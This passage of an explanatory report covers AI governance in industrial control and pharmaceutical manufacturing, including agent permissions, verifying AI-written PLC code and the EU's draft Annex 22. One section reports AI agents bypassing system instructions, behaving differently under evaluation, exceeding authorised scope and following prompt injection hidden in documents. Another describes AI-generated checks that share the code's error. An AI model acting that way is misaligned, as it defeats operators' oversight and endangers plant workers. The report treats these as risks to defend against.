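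If the AI stops working or its accuracy falls below the plant's threshold, staff go back to a method that does not use AI. For the bearing, this could mean inspections at fixed intervals and an ordinary vibration alarm. Where an AI controls equipment, the agencies recommend reverting to conventional automation or manual operation. The plant can then keep running during an AI failure, provided that staff have kept the skills to run it.

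Manual operation may be a weak fallback. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours.

Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes CISA's CI Fortify programme, which asks operators to plan for weeks or months cut off from outside networks. An AI that runs in a supplier's cloud would be unavailable throughout. A plant that can return to conventional automation would cope much better than one where staff would have to turn valves by hand.

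### How many alarms are real

The agencies want operators to know how often an AI raises false alarms and how that compares with the number of real faults it finds. Because faults are rare, even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a plant monitors 100 machines for ten weeks, or 1,000 machine-weeks, and a fault is developing in 1 per cent of those machine-weeks. The AI detects 90 per cent of developing faults and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the machine-weeks without a fault.

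The ten machine-weeks with a fault produce nine alarms, and the AI misses one. The other 990 produce about 50 alarms. Only 9 of roughly 59 alarms are therefore real, or about 15 per cent. In general, if *p* is the proportion of machine-weeks with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = *p*·*d* / (*p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

An AI that caught every fault would raise the share of alarms that are genuine only to 17 per cent, but cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask for the false alarm rate, which Honeywell omits from its account of its alarm predictions at Port Arthur. In their generator example, the agencies require erroneous alarms to be "rare" but give no number.

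Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. The plant in the example gets about six alarms a week, five of them false. If each inspection takes two hours, staff spend twelve hours a week to find about one developing fault, which may be worthwhile if the fault would have wrecked a generator. If the AI could stop the machines itself, the same error rate would cause about five needless shutdowns a week. A model can therefore be useful as an adviser but unfit to control the equipment.

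The inspections filter out most of the false alarms. Suppose a technician with a handheld vibration meter also detects 90 per cent of real faults and wrongly reports a fault in 5 per cent of healthy machines. About eight real faults and two or three false ones would remain after the inspection, so 77 per cent of repairs would be necessary. But the number of missed faults would rise from one to about two.

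This improvement depends on the technician taking a separate measurement instead of rereading the sensor that misled the AI. Technicians may also stop checking carefully after a long run of false alarms. The agencies warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error.

### A written instruction and a missing permission

An AI agent can start actions through other software, so it could do more than recommend a new bearing. To keep an agent advisory, a plant can give it a written instruction, such as "never change a setpoint", or an account without write access. The instruction works only if the agent obeys it, while the account restriction works either way.

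The model processes a written instruction along with everything else it reads, and whether the setpoint changes depends on what the model does next. A separate program checks permissions. Because the agent's account has no right to change setpoints, that program rejects any command to do so, whatever led the model to send it.

In May 2026, the Australian government's cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, including CISA, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has write access across the file system. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete logs even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group. If its account had no right to delete logs, the second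 part of the request would have failed.

Instructions can also fail without a malicious employee. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides a command in a document that the agent reads, such as a supplier's repair note. According to ASD's ACSC, agents may also bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and may behave differently during evaluation. Good test results are therefore limited evidence that an agent will obey an instruction in the plant. In September 2026, OpenAI reportedly shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over concerns about deception and about the model exceeding its authorised scope.

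Permissions can fail as well, usually because somebody grants too many. An agent without write access may also get around the restriction by sending a request to a second agent that has it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent the minimum access for its task, checking permissions at every request, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions or writing to logs. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, James Maude of the security company BeyondTrust recommends reducing standing privileges, meaning access that stays open when nobody needs it.

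Written instructions are still useful, and the six agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules as one layer of protection. Permissions can block a command but not bad advice. An agent without write access can still recommend 900 °C to an operator who has that access. An instruction to stay within the table of heating times might prevent this. If it does not, the plant relies on the operator's judgement and the range the PLC enforces.

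The six agencies wrote mainly about business IT and refer readers to the December 2025 guidance for governing AI in OT. But they are stricter than that guidance about what AI agents may do, and would limit them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend that high-stakes actions require both human approval and agreement among several agents, so they seem to expect some organisations to exceed that limit. Agreement among agents adds little if they all run on the same model and share its errors. The agencies also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

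### Later guidance and surveys of adoption

CISA and four other US government bodies have since co-authored *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which advises against trusting a user or device merely because it is already inside an industrial network. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*, lists stronger identity and access controls, zones, and conduits among the guide's priorities. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. A plant could put its maintenance AI in its own zone, with a single conduit that carries sensor data out of the plant.

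In October 2026, NSA issued its own zero-trust advice for OT in national security and defence settings. Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports NSA's view that adding AI to OT creates new ways to attack and disrupt it.

Surveys from 2026 by Cisco and Rockwell Automation, which both sell industrial technology, suggest that industrial use of AI is common, but their headline figures do not separate AI that advises from AI that controls equipment. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026) reports that Cisco surveyed more than 1,000 decision-makers in manufacturing, utilities and transport. Sixty-one per cent said that they were deploying AI at scale, and 40 per cent named cybersecurity as a top barrier to adoption. Automation World's *Digital Transformation is Considered Essential by Most Manufacturers,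 Report Finds* reports that Rockwell surveyed over 1,500 manufacturers and classed 34 per cent as "AI-augmented", a label that could cover anything from a maintenance forecast to a model that adjusts a furnace.

In its 2026 survey, Honeywell asked about autonomy only for AI that protects OT networks from attack. Trend's *Honeywell*, a news report on the survey, puts autonomous or agentic threat detection at 23 per cent. Most of the AI in the survey assisted human analysts. Autonomous detection may not involve any control of machinery, since a program can detect an intruder and only raise an alarm.

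Takepoint Research also surveyed organisations about AI for OT security, in a study sponsored by two security suppliers. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 5.0 per cent of respondents had AI agents in production for this purpose. Only 11.9 per cent had drawn up and checked a formal list of the AI decisions that might directly affect a physical process, a safety system or the plant's ability to keep running. Without such a list, a plant cannot be sure that it has put a person in the loop for every decision that needs one.

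## AI-drafted designs and controller code: the engineer's sign-off

Network permissions can keep an AI from changing a running machine, but they do not keep its mistakes out of the plant if an engineer approves a flawed drawing or control program. During design, the protection an advisory rule gives therefore depends on what the engineer does before signing.

### The ethics case on AI-drafted documents

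In the United States, a licensed professional engineer takes responsibility for plans and reports by putting a personal seal on them. The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applies the society's code of ethics to individual cases. Its Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns groundwater works, not machinery, but its reasoning applies to any document an engineer seals.

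A client hired an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", to write a report on a contaminant and design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site. Engineer A had strong technical skills but was less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A gave the client's information to an AI program, which drafted the report, and used an AI drafting tool to produce the plans and specifications. The drafting tool was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it.

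Engineer A checked the report carefully, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, and then sealed it. Engineer A gave the plans only a brief review and a few adjustments to suit the site. The client was satisfied with the report apart from its uneven style, but found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

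The board did not consider it unethical in itself to use AI for either document. It found that the careful check had kept the report under Engineer A's direction and control. Engineer A was still at fault for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. Engineer A also acted unethically by failing to maintain "responsible charge" over the plans before sealing them.

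NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering work from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or have authority over the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in their development does not count. This standard is stricter than a rule that only requires human review, because an engineer who receives a complete AI design and checks every dimension could still fail to meet it.

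The board compares using AI to directing an engineering intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints before the work starts, challenges the resulting proposals, and accepts a design only after understanding it and confirming that it meets professional standards.

The board seems to have been more lenient about the report than about the plans, since a thorough check was enough even though the AI had written the whole first draft. The board does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that Engineer A had observed the site for over a year and could judge the report's content independently. Choosing which safety features to include in the plans, by contrast, was an engineering decision that Engineer A had left to a tool.

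The opinion is also unclear about disclosure. In its discussion, the board writes that the AI's contribution warranted telling the client, but it concludes that engineers don't have to disclose AI use unless their contract requires it. It recommends that they consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

State boards, rather than professional societies such as NSPE, issue and withdraw engineering licences. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool that neither state law nor its own rules directly ban, but the ordinary rules on sealing documents still apply. *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, a summary by the training provider PDH-Pro, lists sealing documents prepared without the engineer's direct supervision among the most common violations in disciplinary cases from 2024 and 2025.

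Many US states do not require a licence for engineers who work only on their employer's products or equipment. The person who approves a PLC program in a factory may therefore have no licence to lose. A manufacturer that wants its staff to meet the standard of responsible charge has to write it into its procedures.

### From a request to a running machine

Engineers often program PLCs in Structured Text, a language that resembles Pascal. A PLC works in repeated scans. In each scan it reads its inputs, runs the program once and updates its outputs. The program can store values between scans, so the same inputs may produce different outputs depending on what happened in earlier scans.

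If an engineer asks an LLM to write the program for a conveyor, the code should go through eight steps before it reaches the machine. Each step combines work that software can do with a decision that a person has to make.

| Step | What software can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Point out gaps and contradictions | What the machine must do and must never do |
| Draft | Write the code | Which constraints, signals and existing code the AI receives |
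| Compilation | Find errors in syntax, data types and signal names | Whether a compiler warning matters |
| Formal check | Search for any sequence of inputs that breaks a written rule | Which rules to check, and what to do if the result is inconclusive |
| Simulation | Run the code against a model of the plant | Which situations to simulate, and whether the model is realistic enough |
| Review | Highlight changes and suspicious lines | Whether the code does what the plant needs |
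| Test on non-production hardware | Apply inputs and record outputs and timing | Whether the results justify installing the code |
| Download | Confirm that the file is the tested version | Whether and when to install it |

In the formal check, a model checker searches all the input sequences that its model of the program allows, whereas an ordinary test runs the program only on inputs that somebody has chosen. The model checker shows the engineer any sequence that breaks the rule. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes PLCverif, a tool from the physics laboratory CERN that has been in production since 2019 and gives engineers ready-made patterns for writing requirements. Engineers can also translate Structured Text into the programming language C and check the result with general verification tools. According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), Ukegbu and Mehrpouyan checked 40 real-world programs this way.

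In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) describe an assistant they built at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA. It has four levels of access. At the lowest level, the assistant only answers in text. It writes code when the engineer asks for it, and the engineer starts the compiler. At the highest level, the engineer has to confirm each download to the PLC.

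They demonstrated it on a small machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The model could not write correct code from a list of the machine's signals alone. They also had to explain where the disc magazines were, which way the belt ran, and in what order the discs reached the actuators. This is a practical reason for an engineer to be involved before the AI writes a draft, which responsible charge also requires.

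In the published example, the engineer downloads the code straight after it compiles. That may be acceptable for a demonstration machine that sorts discs, but on a press it would skip the checks most likely to find a dangerous error. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that judging whether the code works correctly requires hardware testing or expert review as well as compilation.

The assistant's download function lets the AI act after approval, so a plant that denies AI all write access would have the engineer install the file from a separate workstation.

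### A program that restarts a motor

An invented example shows what each check can find. The specification for a small machine reads: "The start button starts the motor, the stop button stops it, and the motor must not run while the guard is open." An LLM writes this program, in which `Start` and `Stop` are true while somebody presses the button:

```
IF Start THEN
    RunRequest := TRUE;
END_IF;

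IF Stop THEN
    RunRequest := FALSE;
END_IF;

Motor := RunRequest AND GuardClosed;
```

Once the engineer has declared the variables, the program compiles. It also passes the obvious test, because opening the guard stops the motor. The fault appears when the guard closes again:

| Scan | Start button | Guard | RunRequest | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressed | Closed | TRUE | On |
| 2 | Released | Closed | TRUE | On |
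| 3 | Released | Open | TRUE | Off |
| 4 | Released | Closed | TRUE | On |

Opening the guard turns off the motor but does not cancel the stored request to run. If an operator opens the guard to clear a jam and a colleague pushes it shut, the motor restarts without anyone pressing the button, possibly while the operator's hand is still inside.

The compiler cannot find this fault because every line is valid. A formal check against the original specification would not find it either, because the motor never runs while the guard is open. A person has to recognise that the specification is incomplete and add a rule that the motor may turn on only in a scan in which the start button changes from released to pressed. A model checker can then produce the four scans in the table as a counterexample. A simulation would reveal the fault only if somebody included a scenario that closes the guard again.

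The natural repair is to make an open guard cancel the request:

```
IF Stop OR NOT GuardClosed THEN
    RunRequest := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

This prevents the restart in the table, but the model checker would find another. If the start button sticks down, the program renews the request as soon as the guard closes, and the motor starts again. The program has to respond to a new press of the button, not to the button being down. A reviewer who had just seen the first repair succeed could easily miss this second fault.

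A real machine would also need a safety circuit that stops the motor independently of this program. If an AI writes code for that circuit, functional safety standards treat the AI as a development tool and set requirements for its use.

### How often AI-written code works

Early research systems relied heavily on compilers and model checkers to correct the language models' mistakes. Kersting and Benndorf report that LLM4PLC, published in 2024, raised the success rate on a manufacturing testbed from 47 to 72 per cent. A later system, Agents4PLC, used GPT-4o and produced verifiable code for 68 per cent of easy tasks and 42 per cent of medium ones, but its benchmark had only 23 tasks. Studies from 2026 used newer models and more tasks, and judged correctness in different ways.

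Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight models 301 programming tasks. Two PLC engineers had reviewed the requirements and reference program for each task. The researchers ran each AI-written program and its reference on the same inputs and compared every output after every scan. Across four ways of generating the code, 84 per cent of attempts compiled and 72 per cent matched the reference throughout. When GPT-5.5 worked directly from the specification, its code compiled in 97 per cent of tasks and matched the reference in 84 per cent.

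The models did much worse on longer programs. Working directly from the specification, they matched the reference in 87 per cent of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but in only 49 per cent of those with more than 80. A factory's program can be far longer.

In the study, 157 programs compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. Common causes were incorrect output updates, mistakes in arithmetic or limits, and timing errors. Another 15 programs had reset or priority errors and 14 mishandled stored values, which are the kinds of mistake behind the motor restart. Many faults were brief. In one program, a light came on one scan late and then behaved normally. A test that checked only the last scan of each scenario would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs.

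Even a program that matched at every scan could be wrong in a situation the benchmark did not include, and half the tasks had 15 scans or fewer. The comparison also does not show what the outputs would do to a machine. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *PLCWorld* by connecting each program to a simulated plant. In their example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the workpiece, even though the commands were in the right order.

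In one simulation study, six models wrote programs for 100 tasks under varying conditions. Each program was checked separately for whether it finished the job and whether it broke a safety constraint. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 per cent of both easy and medium cases, but in 25 per cent of hard cases, where independent jobs had to share equipment. In hard motion-control tasks, its programs broke a safety constraint in 65 per cent of the cases that ran. The simulation leaves out contact forces and bending parts, so a program that passes could still fail on a real machine.

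*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed at the appliance maker Midea and its robotics subsidiary KUKA, that lets an AI agent compile its code, run a test copy with artificial inputs, and repair any faults it finds. On 117 tasks with seven models, 99 per cent of programs compiled and 73 per cent passed a formal check. Without the added tools and instructions, 55 per cent passed the check.

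A program passed if it satisfied only 80 per cent or more of the properties checked, so it could pass while breaking the one property that prevents a restart. The formal check also counted inconclusive results as failures, so some of the programs that failed may have been correct. In a separate analysis of 32 programs with timers, the checker was inconclusive on all 174 properties. Timers are common in machine control, so a plant that relies on formal checking should find out which parts of its code the tool can analyse.

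The system did less well when the code had to fit into an existing project. On 65 such tasks, 89 per cent of programs compiled, but their outputs averaged only 52 out of 100 for agreement with a reference program. One task, based on a refinery, required a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. The agent's program compiled but used 2,500 for both. The agent found the error when it simulated low flow, and then corrected it.

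Tu and colleagues' system cancels all earlier test results after any edit and repeats the checks. It also confirms that the delivered file is the one that compiled. Plants could adopt the same retesting rule in change management; otherwise, an engineer who alters one line after approval installs code that nobody has tested. A plant also has to limit the agent's access to a test controller, because on a live machine an artificial input could make the program register an open guard as closed.

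It is unclear how far these gains carry over to other tasks. When Kim and colleagues ran an adapted version of SemaPLC with GPT-5.5 in their simulated plant, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 alone in two of six task groups and less often in the other four. Better models will probably raise all these scores, but an engineer cannot tell from even a high average score whether the program waiting for approval is faulty.

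### Why a model should not approve its own work

AI can help with testing without approving anything. It can suggest situations the engineer has not considered, such as opening the guard while the start button is stuck. Chen and colleagues used LLMs this way to propose input sequences for their benchmark, but got the expected outputs by running the reference program. A plant without a reference program needs a person to decide what the correct outputs are.

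If the same model writes both the program and the expected outputs, the same mistake can appear in both. For example, an LLM might write the faulty program above, which restarts the motor when the guard closes, along with a test that checks that the motor stops when the guard opens and runs again when it closes. The faulty program would pass this test, but would fail it once an engineer corrected the program.

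Kim and colleagues found an error of this kind in code from an adapted version of Agents4PLC. The program was meant to make a machine hand a workpiece to a receiver. It kept the machine from releasing the workpiece until the receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver could not confirm until the machine let go. The system had also generated the properties used to check the program, and these contained the same mistake, so the program passed the check even though it could never complete the handover.

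Chen and colleagues measured how reliable such tests are by having models write them for 24 tasks. The models wrote the tests in a separate session before any code existed, so they could not copy the program's behaviour. The researchers then ran the reference program through the 138 sets of tests that worked reliably. It passed every test in only 75 of them, so the other 63 sets, or 46 per cent, would have rejected a correct program.

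Shared errors can greatly reduce the value of a test. Suppose 20 of every 100 AI-written programs are faulty and a test catches 90 per cent of faults. If the test's errors are independent of the program's, two faulty programs get through. But if half of the faults come from a misreading that is also built into the test, all ten of those programs get through. The test still catches 90 per cent of the other faults, so one more does too, for a total of eleven.

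Even a different model may misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. It is safer for an engineer who did not prompt the model for the code to write the expected results from the specification before seeing the program. The furnace standard NFPA 86 similarly requires a second qualified person to validate safety software.

People also write faulty tests. PLC engineers who audited the published benchmark that Tu and colleagues used found defects in the checks for 43 of its 117 tasks. If a program and a test disagree, someone therefore has to check the specification, and sometimes the machine, to find out which is wrong.

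### Whether review cancels the time saved

Published evidence suggests that using AI to write code saves time, despite the common objection that checking the code takes as long as writing it. But this evidence is weaker than the headline figures imply.

Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Spec2Control* that AI can save 94 to 96 per cent of the labour of turning a written specification into a control diagram. They work for ABB, which is building the system into its commercial tools. They estimate that an engineer needs 86 to 128 minutes to draw the diagram for one section of a plant, but five minutes to correct the AI's version. These figures exclude the time needed to check that the diagram does what the specification requires, because an engineer's own diagram needs that check too.

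The researchers put this check at a median of about 43 minutes. With the check included, the manual method takes 128 to 171 minutes and the AI method takes 48, so the saving falls to between 63 and 72 per cent. An AI diagram may take longer to check, since nobody can explain why it looks the way it does. If checking it took twice as long, the saving would be between 29 and 47 per cent. If it took nearly three times as long, there would be no saving under the lower estimate of drawing time.

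Koziolek and colleagues estimated all of these times without observing engineers at work. They allowed, for example, one minute to review each connection, and assumed that drawing a diagram takes two to three times as long as reviewing it. Because their calculation assumes that review is faster, it cannot show whether review takes as long as writing.

Their accuracy figures also leave out logic that needs careful review. GPT-5 made 98.6 per cent of the connections in the main control strategies correctly, but the researchers did not score the additional logic around those strategies because engineers can build it in many valid ways. That logic includes interlocks, and an error in one could restart a motor. The researchers rely on simulation and acceptance tests before installation to catch such faults.

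Tu and colleagues report that PLC development time fell by an average of 45 per cent across several internal projects. For a typical custom project, which takes about one person-month, this would save roughly two working weeks. The figure is more useful than ABB's because it comes from real projects, but it is based on internal reports, not a controlled comparison. One engineer described finishing the code for an urgent job in a day, but commissioning at the customer's site was still to come.

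AI probably saves time on routine code, where a reviewer can compare a familiar pattern with the specification. It is likely to save less on interlocks and shared equipment, where the reviewer has to work through many sequences of events. To measure the saving, a company could record the total time from specification to accepted machine for similar projects with and without AI, and count the faults that appear during commissioning. It should not base its schedule on the 95 per cent figure, which would leave the engineer five minutes for a job that takes an estimated 43 minutes just to review.

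## Medicines manufacturing: the draft European rule on AI

Most factories can decide how thoroughly to test AI-written code before an engineer approves it. Medicine manufacturers in the EU have less freedom because government inspectors examine how they test their equipment and software. In July 2025, the European Commission published Annex 22, a draft rule on which AI models these manufacturers may use and what evidence they need. The draft restricts types of model only in functions that it classes as critical, and it does not restrict write access.

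### The guide and its inspectors

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of standards that medicine factories follow so that every batch is safe and meets its specification. The EU's GMP guide is Volume 4 of EudraLex, the Commission's collection of rules on medicines. The guide's chapters cover general subjects such as documentation, and its annexes cover specific ones such as computerised systems (Annex 11). The draft Annex 22 would supplement Annex 11 for systems that contain an AI model.

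RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reports that an inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) developed the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspectorates that extends beyond the EU. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) states that the group consists of senior inspectors from national authorities across the European Economic Area, so the people who would enforce the rule helped to write it.

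Opinions differ on the guide's legal force. The software supplier IntuitionLabs (2026) notes that the binding duties come from EU legislation and that the guide helps to interpret them. IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, treats the annexes as regulation in *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026). The difference is small for a factory, because inspectors judge it against the guide, and a factory that seriously fails can lose the certificate it needs to supply the EU market.

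Inspectors look at a company's reasoning as well as its equipment. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, says of the existing annex on sterile medicines that inspections may find controls without a clear rationale. He adds that manufacturers have to be able to explain their strategy. For an AI model, the explanation would start with the test records. Under the draft, the manufacturer must have and review these records even if a supplier trained and tested the model.

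The rule could also affect factories outside Europe, because companies exporting medicines to the EU must meet EU GMP wherever they operate (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*).

### What makes an application critical

The text, which also appears as PIC/S's *Annex 22*, applies to AI in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity (keeping records complete, accurate and protected from improper changes). A model that sorts tablets is critical because one wrong acceptance can send a defective tablet to a patient, while a program that improves the wording of a training slide is normally not critical.

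Many uses are harder to classify. IFPMA describes generative AI that drafts reports for trained staff to check. Some of these reports could go into the files a company submits to regulators. A company could argue that the human check makes the AI's impact indirect, but an inspector could reply that the report affects product quality no matter who approves it.

The draft does not define "direct impact". In its consultation response, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected to this and warned that cautious companies might treat too many uses as critical and delay adopting AI. ISPE also considers two classes too few and prefers existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality.

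### Static and deterministic models

In critical applications, the draft permits only machine-learning models that are static (fixed during use) and deterministic (the same input always produces the same output). Models that fail either condition, and LLMs, "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

An LLM with fixed parameters is static but not necessarily deterministic, because it can still give different answers to the same prompt. A deterministic model can output a probability instead of a yes or no. For example, an image model that estimates a 97 per cent chance of a defect is deterministic as long as it always gives the same estimate for the same image.

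Both conditions are there because test results should still apply after the test. Drapeau describes validation as a claim that evidence from yesterday's system remains valid because today's system is similar enough. If a model retrains itself overnight, the factory has test results for a version it no longer runs. If the output varies, one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct, so the factory needs repeated tests to estimate how often the model goes wrong.

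Neither condition ensures that a model is accurate or that it judges the same tablet consistently. Two photographs of the same tablet differ slightly in angle and lighting, so they are different inputs, and the model may accept one and reject the other.

The drafters present the exclusion of LLMs as a consequence of these conditions. However, engineers can remove much of the randomness from an LLM by making it always choose the most likely next word. A company that did this might argue that its model was deterministic, but the draft would still exclude the model because it rules out LLMs by name.

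The draft allows manufacturers to use generative AI and LLMs in non-critical applications if adequately qualified and trained people are responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose. It calls this human-in-the-loop. It makes no such exception for critical applications. Read literally, the draft bars LLMs from even advising on a critical decision that a person then makes. This goes further than the nine agencies' warning against using LLMs for safety decisions.

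### A model that accepts or rejects tablets

The draft illustrates its test measures with a model that classifies products as "accept" or "reject". For example, a factory that photographs 100,000 white tablets an hour might replace its older image software with a static model that estimates the probability that each tablet is defective. An air jet would blow the rejected tablets off the belt. IFPMA describes the incentive for such a change in the inspection of injectable medicines, where conventional software rejects many good units that staff may have to reinspect by hand.

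The factory first defines the intended use. An expert in the process approves a description of the tablets, the cameras, the lighting, and the common and rare defects. The description also divides the images into subgroups, for example by tablet press and type of defect.

The same expert is responsible for the acceptance criteria, which the factory must approve before the test. Two useful measures are sensitivity, the share of defective tablets that the model rejects, and specificity, the share of good tablets that it accepts. The factory may not set the criteria below the level that the old process achieved. An average can hide a decline, as in these invented results for 1,000 defective tablets:

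| Defect | Tablets tested | Old software rejected | New model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipped edge | 900 | 855 (95%) | 891 (99%) |
| Embedded particle | 100 | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 945 (94.5%) | 961 (96.1%) |

The new model rejects more defective tablets overall but misses three times as many particles, which may be the greater danger to patients. The draft allows different criteria for different subgroups, so the factory can require a model to detect at least 90 per cent of particles, a criterion this model would fail.

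The comparison depends on knowing how well the old process worked. The factory can test its old software on the same tablets, but according to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. ISPE asked the drafters to require a comparison only where a direct one is possible, because introducing AI may change the process.

The test set must be large enough for adequate statistical confidence, but the draft gives no number. If a model catches a proportion *p* of one type of defect, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent examples is *p*ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model catches at least 99 per cent, the factory needs 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. This requires at least 299 tablets with the defect, and the model must catch them all. A factory that sees only ten tablets with this defect a year may have to make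 defective ones deliberately. It could generate images with AI instead, but the draft advises against this and requires a full justification.

The test data must also be independent of the training data. If the model trained on a photograph of one chipped tablet, a new photograph of that tablet generally cannot go into the final test, because the model could recognise the tablet without learning what a chip looks like. Staff who have seen the test data should not train the model unless a colleague who has not seen it works alongside them. The factory must record how many times it uses the test data. Otherwise, developers could test twenty versions on the same images and keep the one that happened to score best.

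During testing, the system records which features of an image led to each decision. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. If the map highlights a scratch on the conveyor belt, the model may have learned to recognise the belt on which the factory photographed its defective samples. It could then score very well until the factory replaced the belt. A person has to review the recorded features before the factory approves the test results.

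The factory then sets confidence thresholds. It might accept a tablet if the estimated probability of a defect is below 1 per cent, reject it if the probability is above 90 per cent, and mark anything in between as "undecided". Under the draft, manufacturers must set a suitable threshold and should consider an "undecided" result when confidence is very low, but they do not have to use one. A factory that always forced a yes or no would need another way to ensure that the model classified tablets only when it could do so reliably.

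The thresholds also determine the staff's workload. If 1 per cent of tablets are undecided, one person inspecting them all gets 1,000 an hour, or 3.6 seconds for each. At 0.1 per cent, the person has 36 seconds. The factory could instead discard every undecided tablet, which wastes some good ones but does not depend on a hurried inspection.

Thresholds do not catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence about unfamiliar tablets, so the factory also has to monitor whether new images still fall within the range it tested and whether accuracy is declining. A new coating or lamp goes through change control, the medicines industry's form of change management. The factory must fully justify any decision not to retest the model after such a change.

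Once the model has passed, it may accept and reject tablets without anyone approving each decision. This goes beyond advisory use because the air jet acts on the model's output, and accepted tablets move on towards patients. Under EU law, a named Qualified Person must still certify the batch before it is released. The factory must not let the model retrain itself on each day's rejects, but it can collect images of them, train a new version separately, test it and install it as another static model. An LLM could draft a weekly summary of the rejects for a manager if the summary had no direct effect on quality decisions.

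The model in this example sorts tablets but does not adjust the press that makes them. If it also slowed the press whenever chipped tablets became more common, that would be closed-loop control. The draft does not rule this out for a static, deterministic model. It also does not require separate equipment to enforce limits, like the furnace's gas limiter, so any such protection would have to come from the manufacturer's own risk assessment or from other rules.

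### Less testing in exchange for monitored review

A factory could keep the same model advisory by having it highlight suspicious tablets for a human inspector who makes every decision. The draft would then let the factory test the model less but require closer control of the inspector's work. The description of the intended use would have to include the inspector's responsibility. The factory would have to monitor the inspector's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. Where the process is critical and the model lightly tested, someone may have to check every output.

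To measure consistency, the factory could mix known defective tablets into the stream and count how many the inspector catches. Drapeau recommends similarly specific tests for people who review text, such as checking whether they notice an invented reference or a changed fact when short of time. A general course on AI risks would not show whether they can spot such errors.

Even consistent reviewers can miss a pattern that appears only across many outputs. The compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client used AI to classify deviations, which are departures from approved procedures, by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked plausible. When the company compared several months of results, it found that the AI had never rated a deviation at one packaging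 site as high risk, although some should have been. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and gave low or medium ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing.

This is one consultant's account, without figures, but it identifies a weakness in checking outputs one at a time. The company now requires a formal assessment before it uses the tool at a site whose data the model was not trained on. Regular comparisons between sites would also help.

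ISPE objects that a requirement to review every output could discourage the use of machine learning. It suggests automated monitoring that alerts an expert when a result crosses a preset threshold. In Bhandari's case, each rating was believable, so an alert based on individual results might have missed the error, but an alert for a site with no high-risk ratings in three months could have caught it.

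### Objections to a ban by model type

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 with about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that a main theme of the comments was that the guide should not categorically prohibit technologies such as LLMs. Many respondents wanted the rule to depend on how critical the use is and how well the manufacturer controls it. Manufacturers would gain from a looser rule, but their arguments may still be right.

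Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, asks whether the industry holds AI and people to the same standard. Drapeau observes that operators vary from day to day and some laboratory tests on living cells naturally vary, yet manufacturers control both with training, acceptance criteria and monitoring. Variation alone is therefore a poor reason for a ban. A manufacturer could run an LLM many times on the same case and measure how often its answer was unacceptable.

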